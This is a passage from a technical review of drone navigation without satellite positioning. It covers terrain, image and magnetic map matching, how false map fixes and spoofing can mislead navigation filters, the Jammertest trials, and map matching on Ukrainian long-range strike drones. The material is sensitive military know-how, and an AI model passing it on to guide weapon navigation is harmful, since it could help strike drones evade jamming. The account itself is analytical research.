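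A fast drone's altitude estimate may also be inaccurate, because air flowing over the barometer changes the pressure it measures. Stone and colleagues recorded altitude errors above 15 metres and trained a network to correct the barometer. Across five fast flights, average drift was 1.3 per cent with the network and 3.2 per cent without it. But they trained the network on a single airframe, and it assumes that airspeed roughly equals ground speed, so moving it to another drone could reintroduce the error.

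### Computing, weight and price

The computing power required ranges from modest to far more than a small drone can carry. Stone and colleagues' complete system runs on an Nvidia Jetson Xavier NX, a small onboard computer, and averages 42 milliseconds per cycle. It uses conventional feature tracking because some learned thermal trackers take about 30 milliseconds for that step alone, and one of them needs a laptop graphics processor to run that fast.

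Among the systems that Spagnolo and colleagues tested, ORB-SLAM3 runs without a graphics processor and DPVO needs less than 3 gigabytes of graphics memory. The other three used up to about 30 gigabytes on a data-centre processor, so a low error from one of these systems doesn't show that a small drone could match it in flight. Learned inertial models need much less computing power. Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen ran theirs at about 180 cycles a second on a Jetson TX2, an older onboard computer.

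Inertial sensors can be very small, and one of the indoor datasets came from a 41-gram quadrotor. The more accurate types, such as fibre-optic and ring laser gyroscopes, are harder to fit. According to the Belfer Center policy paper *Navigating Without GPS*, limits on size, weight and power rule out many sensors for small loitering munitions, drones that wait over an area before attacking.

Stone and colleagues call their laser range finder, barometer and magnetometer "low-cost" but give no prices or weights. The thermal camera is probably their most expensive sensor, so a drone that needs one to fly at night may cost considerably more than one that can rely on an ordinary camera.

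## Matching the ground below to a stored map

In map matching, a drone finds its position by comparing terrain height, camera images or magnetic readings with a stored map. This position fix can remove most of the error that odometry has accumulated, and the navigation filter can use it much like a satellite position. Radio interference can't affect the comparison, but the drone needs a suitable map before take-off and ground that differs from place to place.

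| Method | What the drone measures | Stored map | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain matching | Height above the ground along the route; altitude above sea level | Elevation map | Flat ground, open water |
| Image matching | Camera image; height and camera angle | Satellite image, 3D model or building outlines | Cloud, darkness, uniform ground |
| Magnetic matching | Small variations in the Earth's magnetic field along the route | Map of magnetic anomalies | Areas without a detailed map |

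The first two methods come from cruise missiles. According to the Belfer Center paper, the US Terrain Contour Matching system entered service in 1983. An image-matching system, the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator, followed on the Tomahawk missile in 1986.

### Terrain height

A radar or laser altimeter measures the distance to the ground. Subtracting it from the altitude gives the height of the terrain:

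ground height = altitude above sea level − height above ground

Suppose an aircraft flies 500 metres above sea level and measures its height above the ground every 100 metres. The readings are 380, 365, 350 and 360 metres, so the ground heights are 120, 135, 150 and 140 metres. At the aircraft's four estimated positions, the map gives 110, 120, 135 and 150 metres, and at the next point it gives 140. The measured heights match the map if the software moves all four positions forward by 100 metres, so the aircraft is 100 metres ahead of its estimated position. A real search also tries sideways shifts.

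Train García and colleagues score each possible position by how closely the measured terrain profile and the stored one rise and fall together, and by the height offset between them. Flat land has no rise and fall to compare. Very rugged land can also cause errors, because the radar pulse may reflect off several surfaces. Turbulence and sharp manoeuvres distort the measured profile.

Height matching can work very close to the ground. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* describes a competition between nine teams, some of which tried matching camera images to satellite images. This proved highly unreliable at such low altitudes. The winners instead compared a height map built in flight with a stored one. Only two other teams flew autonomously for more than 100 metres, and both drifted too much to reach more than two waypoints.

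### The magnetic field

Rocks contain different amounts of magnetic minerals, so the Earth's magnetic field is slightly stronger in some places than in others. A single reading may match many places on a stored magnetic map, but a sequence of readings along a route may match only one. This method doesn't depend on light or visible landmarks, and its developers say it can work over water.

The drone's motors, wiring and electronics also produce magnetic fields, which the software has to separate from the field of the rocks. According to the Belfer Center, no high-resolution magnetic anomaly map of the whole world is publicly available, which is a further obstacle.

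Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ recently flew a magnetic navigation system, AQNav, on the Lumberjack attack drone. *Ten dron nie potrzebuje GPS. Czyta magnetyczny odcisk Ziemi*, published by Spider's Web, reports that the companies released neither the accuracy nor the flight time. The drone also used visual navigation, so the flight doesn't show how well magnetic matching works alone. In earlier tests on other aircraft, with flights of more than two hours, the best recorded position error was under 74 metres.

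### Learned image matching

Learned methods compare descriptors rather than pixels, because a change of light or season can alter every pixel and make direct comparison unreliable. A descriptor is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from an image. The network in *Satellite-Free Training for Drone-View Geo-Localization* (2026) produces descriptors of 768 numbers.

The network usually trains on pairs of images, one from a drone and one from a satellite, and learns to give similar descriptors to images of the same place. To measure similarity, the software scales each descriptor to length one, multiplies the two descriptors entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, if descriptors had only two numbers, a drone image with the descriptor (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 against a satellite image with (0.6, 0.8) and 0.80 against one with (1, 0).

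A common measure of how badly the network is doing, called InfoNCE, is

loss = −log(e^(s⁺/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ))

Here s⁺ is the score of the correct satellite image, the sum covers all the satellite images in the training batch, and τ sets how strongly differences in score affect the fraction. If the correct image scores 0.96, the only wrong one scores 0.80 and τ is 0.1, the fraction is 0.83 and the loss is 0.18. If both images had the same score, the loss would be 0.69. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss.

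Before a flight, the software divides the satellite map into tiles and stores a descriptor for each. In the air, it calculates a descriptor for the camera image and ranks the tiles by similarity, a step called retrieval. Benchmarks usually report top-1 recall, the share of drone images for which the correct tile ranks first.

Retrieval can pick the wrong tile because it looks similar, so many systems add a geometric check. The software matches points, such as road junctions and the corners of buildings, between the camera image and the tile. It then looks for the rotation, scaling and shift that together line up the most points. If most points fit, the tile is probably correct, and the alignment shows where in the tile the drone is.

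The layout of a place can be much more distinctive than its overall content. *SASGeo* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) tested this on artificial maps of roads, buildings, water and field boundaries. In each of 220 trials, software chose among ten candidates, including deliberately similar ones. It chose correctly in 58.6 per cent of trials using a summary of what each map contained, and in 94.5 per cent when it compared the positions of the features. The test did not include recognising roads or buildings in real camera images.

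Some methods match only geometry. The system in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) finds buildings in the camera images and compares their arrangement with a public database of building outlines. It matched a drone's map of 104 buildings against as many as 272,878 in the database. Using only geometry makes the system less sensitive to the colours and shadows in a satellite image, but it works only where there are buildings to match.

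The software also has to bring the two images to the same scale. A camera pointing straight down from height h, with an angle of view α, sees a strip of ground of width

2h tan(α/2)

From 300 metres up, a downward-facing camera with a 60-degree angle of view covers ground about 346 metres wide. If the drone overestimates its height by 10 per cent, the software selects a satellite image that is 10 per cent too wide.

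Satellite maps take up a lot of storage. The map used in *SCC-Loc* (2026), a study of thermal images, covers about 99 square kilometres at 26 centimetres per pixel. That is roughly 1.5 billion pixels, or 4.4 gigabytes of uncompressed colour data. A corridor 500 kilometres long and 2 kilometres wide would need about ten times as much, although compression would reduce both figures.

### Season, snow and darkness

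A network trained on clear summer images may produce quite different descriptors for the same places in winter. Kinnari, Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Season-invariant GNSS-denied visual localization for UAVs*, trained a network to match drone images to aerial photographs despite differences between winter and summer. Kinnari, Renzulli and colleagues (2022), in *LSVL*, applied the approach to maps of up to 100 square kilometres without giving the drone a starting position.

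*VISTA* (2025) compares several methods on six real 3.5-kilometre flights over a Finnish forest during one year. The stored map came from another drone flight, which makes the task easier than matching to satellite images. The table shows the share of overlapping map sections that each method matched correctly when its score threshold was high enough to reject every wrong match.

| Flights compared | VISTA | SuperPoint and SuperGlue | ORB |
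|---|---|---|---|
| Two summer flights | 68.6% | 52.8% | 46.9% |
| Two winter flights | 67.9% | 62.6% | 9.9% |
| Early and late spring | 58.8% | 22.4% | 11.1% |
| Late spring and summer | 60.0% | 17.8% | 1.2% |

SuperPoint and SuperGlue are neural networks that find and match points in images, and ORB finds points with hand-written rules. Both approaches lost most of their matches between late spring and summer. VISTA uses a network only to outline and track objects, and then compares the distances between them. It lost far fewer matches because leaves and snow change the appearance of an object, such as a clearing, more than its position.

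The researchers could set the strict threshold because they knew the true positions, but a drone over unfamiliar ground can't check whether its threshold excludes every wrong match. None of the four comparisons matches a winter flight directly to a summer one.

*Satellite-Free Training for Drone-View Geo-Localization* reports tests in which researchers altered drone images to imitate bad weather but left the satellite images unchanged. The table gives top-1 recall for three methods trained on the University-1652 benchmark.

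| Condition | FSRA | Sample4Geo | WeatherPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 92% | 82% |
| Fog | 31% | 87% | 81% |
| Rain | 24% | 54% | 80% |
| Snow | 15% | 26% | 76% |
| Fog and snow | 2% | 8% | 72% |
| Darkness | 2% | 33% | 69% |

FSRA was the best of the three on clear images and the worst in every other condition, so a high benchmark score in good weather is a poor guide to performance in snow or at night. *WeatherPrompt* (2025) trained its method on images with many kinds of weather. The method scored about 10 percentage points lower than Sample4Geo on clear images and 50 points higher in snow. But the test follows WeatherPrompt's own procedure, so the test conditions were probably much closer to its training data than to that of the other methods. Artificial weather also may not reproduce the way real snow hides roads and field boundaries.

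At night, a drone can use an infrared camera, but its map is usually a daylight satellite image, and warm and cool surfaces don't correspond neatly to light and dark ones. For *A Unified Benchmark and Modality-Adaptive Network for Day-and-Night Drone-View Geo-Localization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected an ordinary drone image, an infrared drone image and a satellite image of each of 8,820 places on the Chinese island of Hainan. They trained and tested methods separately for the two kinds of drone image.

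Out of 882 tiles, the best method ranked the correct one first for 56.1 per cent of ordinary images and 54.0 per cent of infrared ones. With suitable training, infrared was only slightly worse, but the top-ranked tile was wrong for almost half of the images of both types.

Accuracy falls much further without infrared training. When Xu and colleagues trained Sample4Geo on another infrared dataset, IR-VL328, it ranked the correct tile first for 68 per cent of the test images. *Satellite-Free Training for Drone-View Geo-Localization* reports a recall of 17 per cent on that dataset for Sample4Geo trained only on daylight images. The two tests may have used different selections of images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

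Xu and colleagues also report results by landscape. For ordinary images, their method's recall was 70 per cent in towns, 67 per cent over cropland, 65 per cent over forest and 48 per cent on the coast, where large areas of water look alike. The average of these results, weighted by the number of images, is about 63 per cent. This is higher than the overall 56 per cent, probably because each landscape test had fewer tiles to choose from. A drone can narrow the candidates in a similar way if odometry has kept its position error small enough to search only nearby tiles.

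Darkness has less effect on methods that refine a rough position against a 3D model. In *PiLoT v2* (2026), one such method, Render2Loc with the eLoFTR matcher, placed the camera within 5 metres and 5 degrees for 97 per cent of sunny images and 93 per cent of night images. A drone without a rough position may need to get one through retrieval first.

### Height, camera angle and changes on the ground

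Satellite images are taken from almost straight above, while a drone's camera may point to one side and capture the walls of buildings. The difference is greater at low altitude. Sample4Geo, trained on University-1652 and tested on another dataset, SUES-200, had a top-1 recall of 90 per cent on images taken from 300 metres and 71 per cent on images taken from 150 metres.

The method coped well with the seasons, but camera angle had a larger effect in an indoor test in *VISTA*. When both drones' cameras pointed straight down, the method matched 83.5 and 85.0 per cent of overlapping map sections in two experiments, with no wrong matches. When one camera pointed down at an angle, the figures fell to 33.3 and 16.7 per cent.

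A tilted camera also makes the drone's position harder to calculate. The dataset in *VFM-Loc* (2026) includes images taken from 500 metres up with the camera tilted more than 45 degrees. At that height and a 45-degree tilt, the centre of the image shows ground 500 metres away horizontally. If the software relies on a separate estimate of the camera's tilt, a 1-degree error in that estimate moves the calculated position by about 18 metres, compared with 9 metres when the camera points straight down.

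Maps also become outdated. *Spatiotemporal Contrastive Learning for Cross-View Video Localization in Unstructured Off-road Terrains* (2025) reports that models trained only on satellite images from May 2023 failed when the stored map was from another time. The test used off-road terrain seen from the ground, but a drone's network could also learn only how terrain looks on one date.

Trukhina and Vashkelis propose giving less weight to features that may have changed since the map was made. One part of the weight is

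e^(−λa)

where a is the age of the map and λ is how quickly that type of feature tends to change. If λ is 0.1 per year, a feature on a five-year-old map keeps 61 per cent of this part of its weight. A second factor favours rare arrangements, since a straight road may last for decades but look like many other roads. In their simulation, they set the weights by hand, and adding them made no measurable difference.

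No public benchmark appears to cover ground changed by shelling or flooding. Shelling can destroy buildings and cover fields with craters, which would change both how a place looks and the outlines that geometric methods use. A flood hides roads and moves shorelines. Terrain matching might be less affected by shelling, because craters are small compared with hills, but over floodwater the altimeter would measure only a flat surface. Until someone tests these cases, good results on intact farmland are weak evidence that a method will work at a front line.

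### A confident match to the wrong place

*Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) reports that similar-looking places led the software to calculate plausible positions in the wrong part of an indoor map. It highlights a stretch where none of the nine best-ranked images showed the right location, although the map contained an image taken nearby. Both recordings were made in cloudy weather, but the window blinds were in different positions.

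A wrong match can affect a drone's navigation filter the way spoofing does. The filter receives a position with a low stated error and no sign that it is wrong. If the filter's own estimate is still precise, its innovation gate will reject a match to a distant place. But the drone needs a fix most when its estimate has become uncertain, and the gate is then wider and may accept the wrong match.

Suppose a drone's estimated position is correct, but after a long flight on odometry its standard deviation is 100 metres. The image matcher reports a place 250 metres away with a standard deviation of 10 metres. The filter's predicted standard deviation for the innovation is

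√(100² + 10²) ≈ 100.5 metres

With a gate of three standard deviations, the filter accepts any match within about 301 metres of its estimate. Its gain is 0.99, so a wrong match moves the estimate 247.5 metres towards the wrong place and reduces the estimate's standard deviation to about 10 metres. If the next match is correct, it is 247.5 metres from the new estimate, but the gate now extends only about 42 metres, so the filter rejects it.

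A wrong match usually lasts for less time than spoofing, because the drone soon flies over different ground. The software can therefore wait for several matches and check that the matched position moves as far as the drone's odometry measures. Wrong matches over repeated rows of similar fields could still pass this check, since each might be off by the same distance.

The way the matching score varies with position can reveal some doubtful matches. *Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement* (2026) describes a system for aircraft on the ground that calculates the mismatch between an image and the map at many possible positions. A compact marking, such as a painted number, can fix the position in both directions. A painted line gives a trench of low mismatch values because the aircraft could be anywhere along it. If every position scores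 about the same, the match is bad. These checks may still miss a match to the wrong place, because a similar-looking place elsewhere on the map could also produce a single clear low point.

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) adapts a check from satellite navigation. A receiver with more satellites than it needs can test whether all their signals fit one position and exclude a faulty satellite. A camera system can do the same with points in an image, to limit the probability of "hazardous misleading information", a dangerously wrong position with no alarm. The check is suited to cases where a few points are bad and most are good. If all the points fit a similar building in another street, they agree with one another and the check can miss the error, as it can with a consistent set of false satellite signals.

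Software can also withhold a doubtful fix and continue on odometry. Trukhina and Vashkelis accept a fix only if

P(false) < M / (F + M)

where M is the cost of rejecting a correct fix and F is the cost of accepting a false one. If a false fix is nine times as costly, the software should accept only matches with less than a 10 per cent chance of being false. The hard part is estimating that chance. A network can give a high score to a wrong match, and the relationship between score and accuracy may change in snow or at night. Their simulation used the gap between the best and second-best scores, which they had not calibrated as a probability.

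### A combined system at Jammertest

Train García and colleagues built a system that combines all the main substitutes except magnetic matching. Its central filter estimates the aircraft's motion from accelerometers, gyroscopes, magnetometers, air pressure, airspeed and air temperature. It corrects this estimate using either the satellite receiver or a separate visual navigation unit. The filter continually compares the satellite data with data from the other sensors. If it detects jamming or spoofing, it stops using the satellites and switches to the visual unit.

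That unit can correct the estimate in four ways. Visual odometry supplies velocity. Template matching compares the camera image with images the drone stored on an earlier flight over the same area, when satellite positions were available. This works if the drone's height is between half and twice that of the earlier flight. Over areas the drone has never flown, the unit uses terrain matching at low altitude and satellite image matching at higher altitude. The network that matches satellite images was trained on a dataset of both thermal and daylight images.

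The real test took place at Jammertest, an annual exercise on the Norwegian island of Andøya, about 300 kilometres north of the Arctic Circle (TechSpot, *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying into the sea*, 2026). Companies and public agencies bring equipment there to see how it responds to deliberate jamming and spoofing.

The team's 2025 flight began with five minutes of jamming as the aircraft repeated a surveillance route. The aircraft then received a false position with fixed coordinates, almost no speed and an altitude of 570 metres. According to the paper, the system raised a spoofing warning and removed the satellites from its navigation solution. Template matching then helped the aircraft follow its route for the rest of the flight.

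The paper gives no position error in metres for this flight. It also doesn't test terrain matching or satellite images, which the system flown at Jammertest didn't include. The aircraft could store images of its route in advance, which a drone on a one-way flight into hostile territory usually can't do. The false position was also fairly easy to detect, because an aircraft flying at 15 metres a second or more has an airspeed reading that conflicts with a satellite-derived speed of nearly zero.

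Slower spoofing would be a harder test. At Jammertest in 2024, Norwegian specialists increased the strength of a false signal over about 40 minutes, and the reported location of the test site moved into the Norwegian Sea. Train García and colleagues don't report a flight with similarly gradual spoofing.

The errors they do report for terrain and satellite matching come from recorded flights, which they processed afterwards in a simulator.

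| Test | Distance | Reported position error |
|---|---|---|
| Jammertest 2025: odometry and template matching, real interference | Not given | Not given |
| Recorded flight: odometry and terrain matching | 187 km | 239 ± 16 m on average |
| Recorded flight: matching to satellite images | 36 km | 31 ± 9 m |

On the 36-kilometre flight, satellite images reduced the error from about 360 metres with visual odometry to 31 metres. The paper also gives the errors as 0.1 and 0.08 per cent of the distance flown, but these percentages are misleading because the same error looks smaller on a longer route. A fix removes accumulated error, so the remaining error depends mainly on the accuracy of the last fix and the distance flown since.

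The organisers' interference makes the Jammertest flight better evidence than a simulation, though the result still comes from the system's own maker.

### Map matching on drones in service

Ukrainian companies and their foreign partners already fit map matching to drones. OSCAR, made by the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, matches camera images to mapped landmarks and sends the position to the autopilot. According to NextGenDefense, the company says OSCAR is accurate to within about 20 metres by day and night, even in fog. The company also reports more than 500,000 kilometres of testing and operational use over 24 months. That total doesn't show how often OSCAR found a position, or how much of the distance it flew at night, in fog or over snow.

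A system made by the American company Vermeer compares images from a drone's cameras with a 3D map stored on board. Fakti.bg, summarising a *New York Times Magazine* article, reports that Ukraine began installing the system in summer 2025 on drones that attack targets deep inside Russia. It works at speeds up to 350 kilometres an hour. The company's founder and a colleague in Ukraine said they had confirmed several hits but gave no examples. Even a confirmed hit wouldn't show how accurate the map matching was, because a drone may use another sensor or a human operator near the target.

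*When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (Axe, 2026) describes "terrain-matching" on the larger one-way attack drones used by Ukraine's special forces. The drones compare the view from a downward-facing camera with an onboard database, which this report calls image matching rather than terrain-height matching. The method would therefore be vulnerable to cloud, darkness and snow, whereas a radar altimeter can work through cloud.

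| System | Accuracy claimed | Who makes the claim | Independent test cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | About 20 m | Twist Robotics | None |
| Vermeer | No figure; several hits | Founder and a colleague | None |
| Ukrainian special forces' drones | No figure | None | None |
| AQNav on Lumberjack | No figure | Northrop Grumman reports a successful demonstration | None |

The Belfer Center proposes using methods in order of accuracy, starting with images, then terrain, then the magnetic field, with inertial sensors as the last resort. Its browser simulation, loc8, gives errors of about 6 metres for images, 28 for terrain and 95 for the magnetic field, but these are targets its author chose, not measurements. In one simulated flight across Pratas Atoll under full cloud, terrain matching supplied 31 of the 41 fixes. Pratas is a low island in open sea, so a real drone would have very little terrain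 to match. The run therefore illustrates how the software switches between methods, but not how well they would work there.

Russian drones may be less advanced in this respect. The Belfer Center paper describes Russian and Chinese designs as relying mostly on inertial navigation for most of the flight and on a single optical or radar-seeking sensor for the final approach. It doesn't discuss the Geran-4 or Geran-5, newer models in Russia's Geran series, so whether they use map matching remains unclear from the paper. Finding a camera on a recovered drone wouldn't be enough to show that it does, because the camera might only be used to recognise a target or send video to an operator. Investigators would need to find a stored map and the software that compares it with the ground.

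## Learned policies running on replacement navigation

A drone can switch from satellite navigation to odometry or map matching without any change to its policy, because the navigation filter still outputs position, velocity and orientation in the same format. But the errors in those estimates follow different patterns, which the policy's training may never have included.

### How the errors differ

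| Position source | Size of the error | Change over time | The goal's apparent position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites without interference | Usually a few metres | Mostly bounded | Stays close to the true one |
| Visual-inertial odometry | At 1% drift, 10 m after 1 km and 100 m after 10 km | Grows, and each error is almost the same as the one before | Moves away slowly |
| Odometry with map fixes | Grows between fixes, then falls to the error of the fix | Changes suddenly at each fix | Jumps in a single step |

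Researchers who add position noise in training usually draw it from a Gaussian (normal) distribution, independently at each step. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the policy acts ten times a second, the average error over ten seconds (100 steps) has a standard deviation of only 0.1 metres. Even a policy without memory benefits from this averaging, because a wrong turn to the left is soon offset by a wrong turn to the right.

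Odometry that drifts by 1 per cent adds only 1 centimetre of error per 1-metre step, but the error reaches 10 metres after a kilometre. Averaging the error over the last 100 steps still gives 9.5 metres, so it removes almost none of the drift.

Adding more noise in training doesn't prepare a policy for odometry drift. With a standard deviation of 10 metres, one reported position would typically differ from the next by about 14 metres along each axis, although the drone had moved only 1 metre. The policy would learn to cope with a position that jumps around the true one, whereas odometry gives a smooth track that gradually moves away from it.

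Independent noise doesn't prepare a policy for a map fix either. With 1-metre noise, a 30-metre jump would practically never occur in training. Smaller jumps would disappear at the next step, so a policy with memory could learn to ignore sudden changes. After a correct map fix, however, the policy should act on the new position because it is more accurate than the old one.

A simulator can imitate both kinds of error cheaply. If e is the position error, the simulator can update it at each step by

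e ← e + drift + noise

and, whenever it simulates a map fix, replace it with the error of the fix:

e ← f

The designer can vary the drift rate, the time between fixes and the size of f from flight to flight. Some values of f should be large, to represent false map matches.

### Tests with independent noise

Joshi, Kapur and Kandath (2023) describe *Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty* as the first systematic study of how noisy sensors affect learned obstacle avoidance on drones. They trained three policies in simulation with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each policy received four numbers: the distances to the goal and to the nearest obstacle along two axes. All four depended on the drone's estimated position, so the policy had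 no separate measurement of the obstacle.

The policy trained without noise failed every time once the test noise reached a standard deviation of about 2 metres. A policy trained with 0.1 metres of noise did better, and its success rate stayed near 70 per cent at up to 3 metres of noise if a filter smoothed the position first. The third policy, trained with 1 metre of noise, succeeded about half the time at 0.3 metres of noise but almost never when there was very little noise. Training with large random errors can therefore make a policy worse at using the smooth positions that odometry supplies.

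Smoothing did not fix a constant error. Joshi and colleagues found that adding random noise to a constantly wrong position could improve the success rate. This may be because the drone had to come within 10 centimetres of the goal. If its estimated position is wrong by half a metre, a policy that steers perfectly stops half a metre away, while one that wanders may pass close enough by chance. That would raise the success rate without making navigation more accurate.

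Lee and Seo (2026), in *Rigidity-Based Multi-UAV Trajectory Optimization for Rapid Cooperative Emergency Target Localization*, tested how a policy trained on correct positions performs with larger position errors. In their simulation, two drones search for an emergency caller's phone by measuring the strength of its signal. A PPO policy chooses their headings once a second, using the drones' reported positions, recent signal strengths, the current estimate of the phone's position and the time elapsed.

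The table shows how long each method took to locate the phone to within 50 metres in 80 per cent of runs. For each error size, 95 per cent of the drones' position errors fall within the stated limit. The "noise-trained" policy was trained with position errors and signal blockage, and the rigidity method is a hand-written rule for finding the most informative arrangement of drones.

| Drones' position error | PPO, not retrained | PPO, noise-trained | Rigidity method |
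|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 s | 31.6 s | 39.0 s |
| About 1 m | 36.2 s | 32.4 s | 39.4 s |
| About 3 m | 36.5 s | 32.7 s | 39.9 s |
| About 20 m | 55.0 s | 41.4 s | 41.5 s |

Errors of up to 3 metres slowed the unretrained policy by about 4 seconds, and errors of 20 metres slowed it by almost 23 seconds. False positions also make the estimate of the phone's position less accurate, but this affects the rigidity method too, which slowed by only 2.5 seconds. Most of the policy's delay therefore probably came from choosing worse headings.

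Lee and Seo emphasise that the rigidity method slows down by a smaller proportion than either policy. But the noise-trained policy was at least as fast as the rigidity method in every condition they tested. The comparison may also make both policies look better than they are, because the phone and the drones' starting point were in the same places in training and testing. A policy could have learned one good route to the phone's location.

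Both the tests and the noise-trained policy's training used independent Gaussian noise for the position errors. At the 20-metre level, the difference between successive errors had a standard deviation of more than 10 metres along each axis, while the drones moved 5 metres between decisions. A 20-metre odometry error would not make a drone's estimated position jump like this, so the policies might do better or worse with odometry than the table suggests.

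### Giving the policy the size of the error

A designer can give the policy the navigation filter's standard deviation, the time since the last map fix and the type of position source in use. The policy can learn from these inputs how cautious to be, but it can't use them to correct its position because they don't show the direction of the error.

Suppose a drone has to stay out of a zone that is stored as coordinates. Just after a good fix, the standard deviation of its position error may be 5 metres, and a margin of 15 metres may be enough. After a long flight on odometry, the standard deviation may be 40 metres, and the equivalent margin is 120 metres. A policy that receives only the position has to use one compromise margin for both cases. Extra inputs about position uncertainty matter less for avoiding a tree or wall, because a depth camera can measure the distance to it directly.

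Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Localization-Uncertainty-Aware UAV Swarm Search for GNSS-Denied Maritime Surveillance*, use position uncertainty in this way, though in a hand-written controller. Their simulated drones search the sea without satellites and locate themselves by measuring distances to one another. Each drone calculates a margin

ε = 3√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)

where σₓ and σᵧ are its position's standard deviations along two axes. Two drones must stay at least 10 metres apart, so the controller keeps their estimated separation above 10 metres plus both margins. If every standard deviation is 0.5 metres, each margin is about 2.1 metres and the drones have to appear at least 14.2 metres apart. The drones also count a patch of sea as searched only if their sensors would have covered it from every position within the margin.

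Fixed margins were less reliable. With a 1-metre margin, the search took 219.4 seconds, compared with 221.1 for the calculated margin. But the true error exceeded 1 metre about 3 per cent of the time and reached nearly 3 metres. A 9-metre margin was large enough and added only about 2 seconds to the search. When the researchers made the distance measurements worse, errors reached 3.6 metres, so a 3-metre margin was no longer enough.

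This shows that the size of the error is useful information, but not that a neural network would learn to use it well. A false map match, like gradual spoofing, can leave the reported standard deviation small when the error is large, and the policy would then rely too heavily on the navigation estimate.

### The route determines how well the drone can localize

In most training, the simulator adds the same position noise wherever the drone flies. On a real drone that navigates by camera, the accuracy of each position estimate depends on what the camera records, and therefore on the route the policy chooses. The policy then uses that estimate to choose where to fly next.

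Suppose a goal is 3 kilometres away across a lake. If odometry drifts by 4 per cent over water, the drone arrives 120 metres off. A 4-kilometre route along the shore, with 1 per cent drift, leaves it 40 metres off, and the drone may also get a map fix from a village on the way. At 15 metres a second, the detour takes about 67 seconds longer. A policy trained with equal noise everywhere will not learn to take the detour, because the direct route always earns more reward in training.

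An existing error can also lead to a larger one. A drone meant to follow the shore but 100 metres off course may fly over the water, where its odometry drifts faster. A policy that turns sharply or flies fast near the ground can also increase drift, because it blurs the images it navigates by. A simulation that adds drift at a fixed rate doesn't include this feedback. To include it, the simulator has to produce realistic images and run the odometry software on them, or at least make drift depend on terrain, speed and turns.

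Yang and colleagues plan for a similar effect in radio ranging. A drone that measures its distance to two reference points gets a good position if the directions to them differ widely and a poor one if they are nearly the same. For two equally accurate distances, the information about position is proportional to

sin²θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. The drones start with triangles of 60 degrees, for which the value is 0.75. Far from the coast they narrow the angle to 45 degrees, which lowers the value to 0.5 but lets the formation reach further out to sea.

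The phone search has the same trade-off, although there the drones are locating something else. A standard method sent both drones towards the phone's estimated position and took 58.1 seconds. The rigidity method typically sent one drone towards the phone and the other away from it, and took 39.0 seconds. Lee and Seo attribute the improvement to measuring from more varied positions, which makes it easier to rule out wrong locations.

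A policy can also learn to move in ways that help its sensors. The followers in Choi and colleagues' lidar swarm, which use no satellite positions or radio messages, were rewarded in training for keeping neighbours in view. Without that reward, the success rate fell from 97 to 67 per cent among closely spaced obstacles, but hardly changed in open space. Another part of the reward encouraged a follower to descend when it could see no other drone. The lidar's field of view extends much further upwards than downwards, so descending can bring the others back into view. A designer could reward a policy for accurate localization in the same way, but only in a simulator where the drone's movement affects that accuracy.

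### Separate coordinate frames

Satellite navigation gives every drone coordinates in one global frame. Odometry measures movement from each drone's own starting point, along axes set by its initial heading, so two drones may give different coordinates for the same place.

Suppose two drones start from a shared origin, but their headings disagree by θ. At a distance r from the origin, one drone's coordinates are misplaced in the other's frame by

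2r sin(θ/2)

For a disagreement of 3 degrees and a distance of 200 metres, this is about 10 metres. At 1 kilometre it is 52 metres.

The displacement is at right angles to the line from the origin. If drone 1 is 200 metres north of the origin and drone 2 is 10 metres to its east, drone 1 will calculate a gap of almost zero or about 20 metres, depending on which way the headings disagree. This is a differential error, like those that spoofing can cause, but it can occur without drift in either drone's odometry. Each drone's estimate of its path may be exact in its own frame, so neither navigation filter will show a large innovation.

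Shared velocities are wrong as well. If a neighbour reports a speed of 20 metres a second, a 3-degree disagreement makes it appear to move sideways at about 1 metre a second. A policy that uses this velocity to predict collisions may then turn to avoid a drone that is flying parallel to it.

Two drones that can measure the direction to each other and exchange messages can find how far their reference frames disagree. If drone 1 measures drone 2 at a bearing of 90 degrees, drone 2 should measure drone 1 at 270. If it measures 273 instead, their frames differ by 3 degrees.

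Lei, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Localization of UAV Swarms in GNSS-Denied Conditions*, join the frames of whole groups using distances alone. Drones measure how long radio signals take to travel between them, and a central computer works out a map of each group from the distances. It then includes the same four drones in two neighbouring maps and looks for the rotation R and the shift t that make

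Σ‖Rpᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

as small as possible. Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the positions of shared drone i in the two maps. Applying the same rotation and shift to the rest of the first map puts all the drones in one frame.

Small measurement errors can still cause larger position errors far away. If the shared drones are 20 metres apart and one is misplaced by 0.5 metres, the rotation could be wrong by about 1.4 degrees, which would misplace a drone 200 metres away by about 5 metres. A map made only from distances may also be a mirror image of the real formation, because both have the same distances. Without further information, the map also can't be aligned with north or with the goal's coordinates.

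### Measuring neighbours directly

Drones that only have to keep their spacing can use relative positioning without a common frame. Relative positioning also does not accumulate error as odometry does, because each measurement is new.

| Sensor | What it measures | Occlusion | Range | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio ranging | Distance | Obstacles can weaken or delay the signal | Hundreds of metres or more, but with missing and noisier readings | Jamming in its radio band; reflections |
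| Camera | Direction; distance needs further information | A hidden drone disappears | Distant drones are only a few pixels wide | Darkness and glare |
| Lidar | Direction and distance | A hidden drone disappears | About 10 m in the swarm of Choi and colleagues | Unaffected by radio jamming; needs a strong reflection |

In Yang and colleagues' model of radio ranging, readings become rarer and less accurate with distance. At 850 metres, half of the readings arrive, and their standard deviation is 1 metre, twice the value at close range. Reflections off the sea can also make the measured distance too long.

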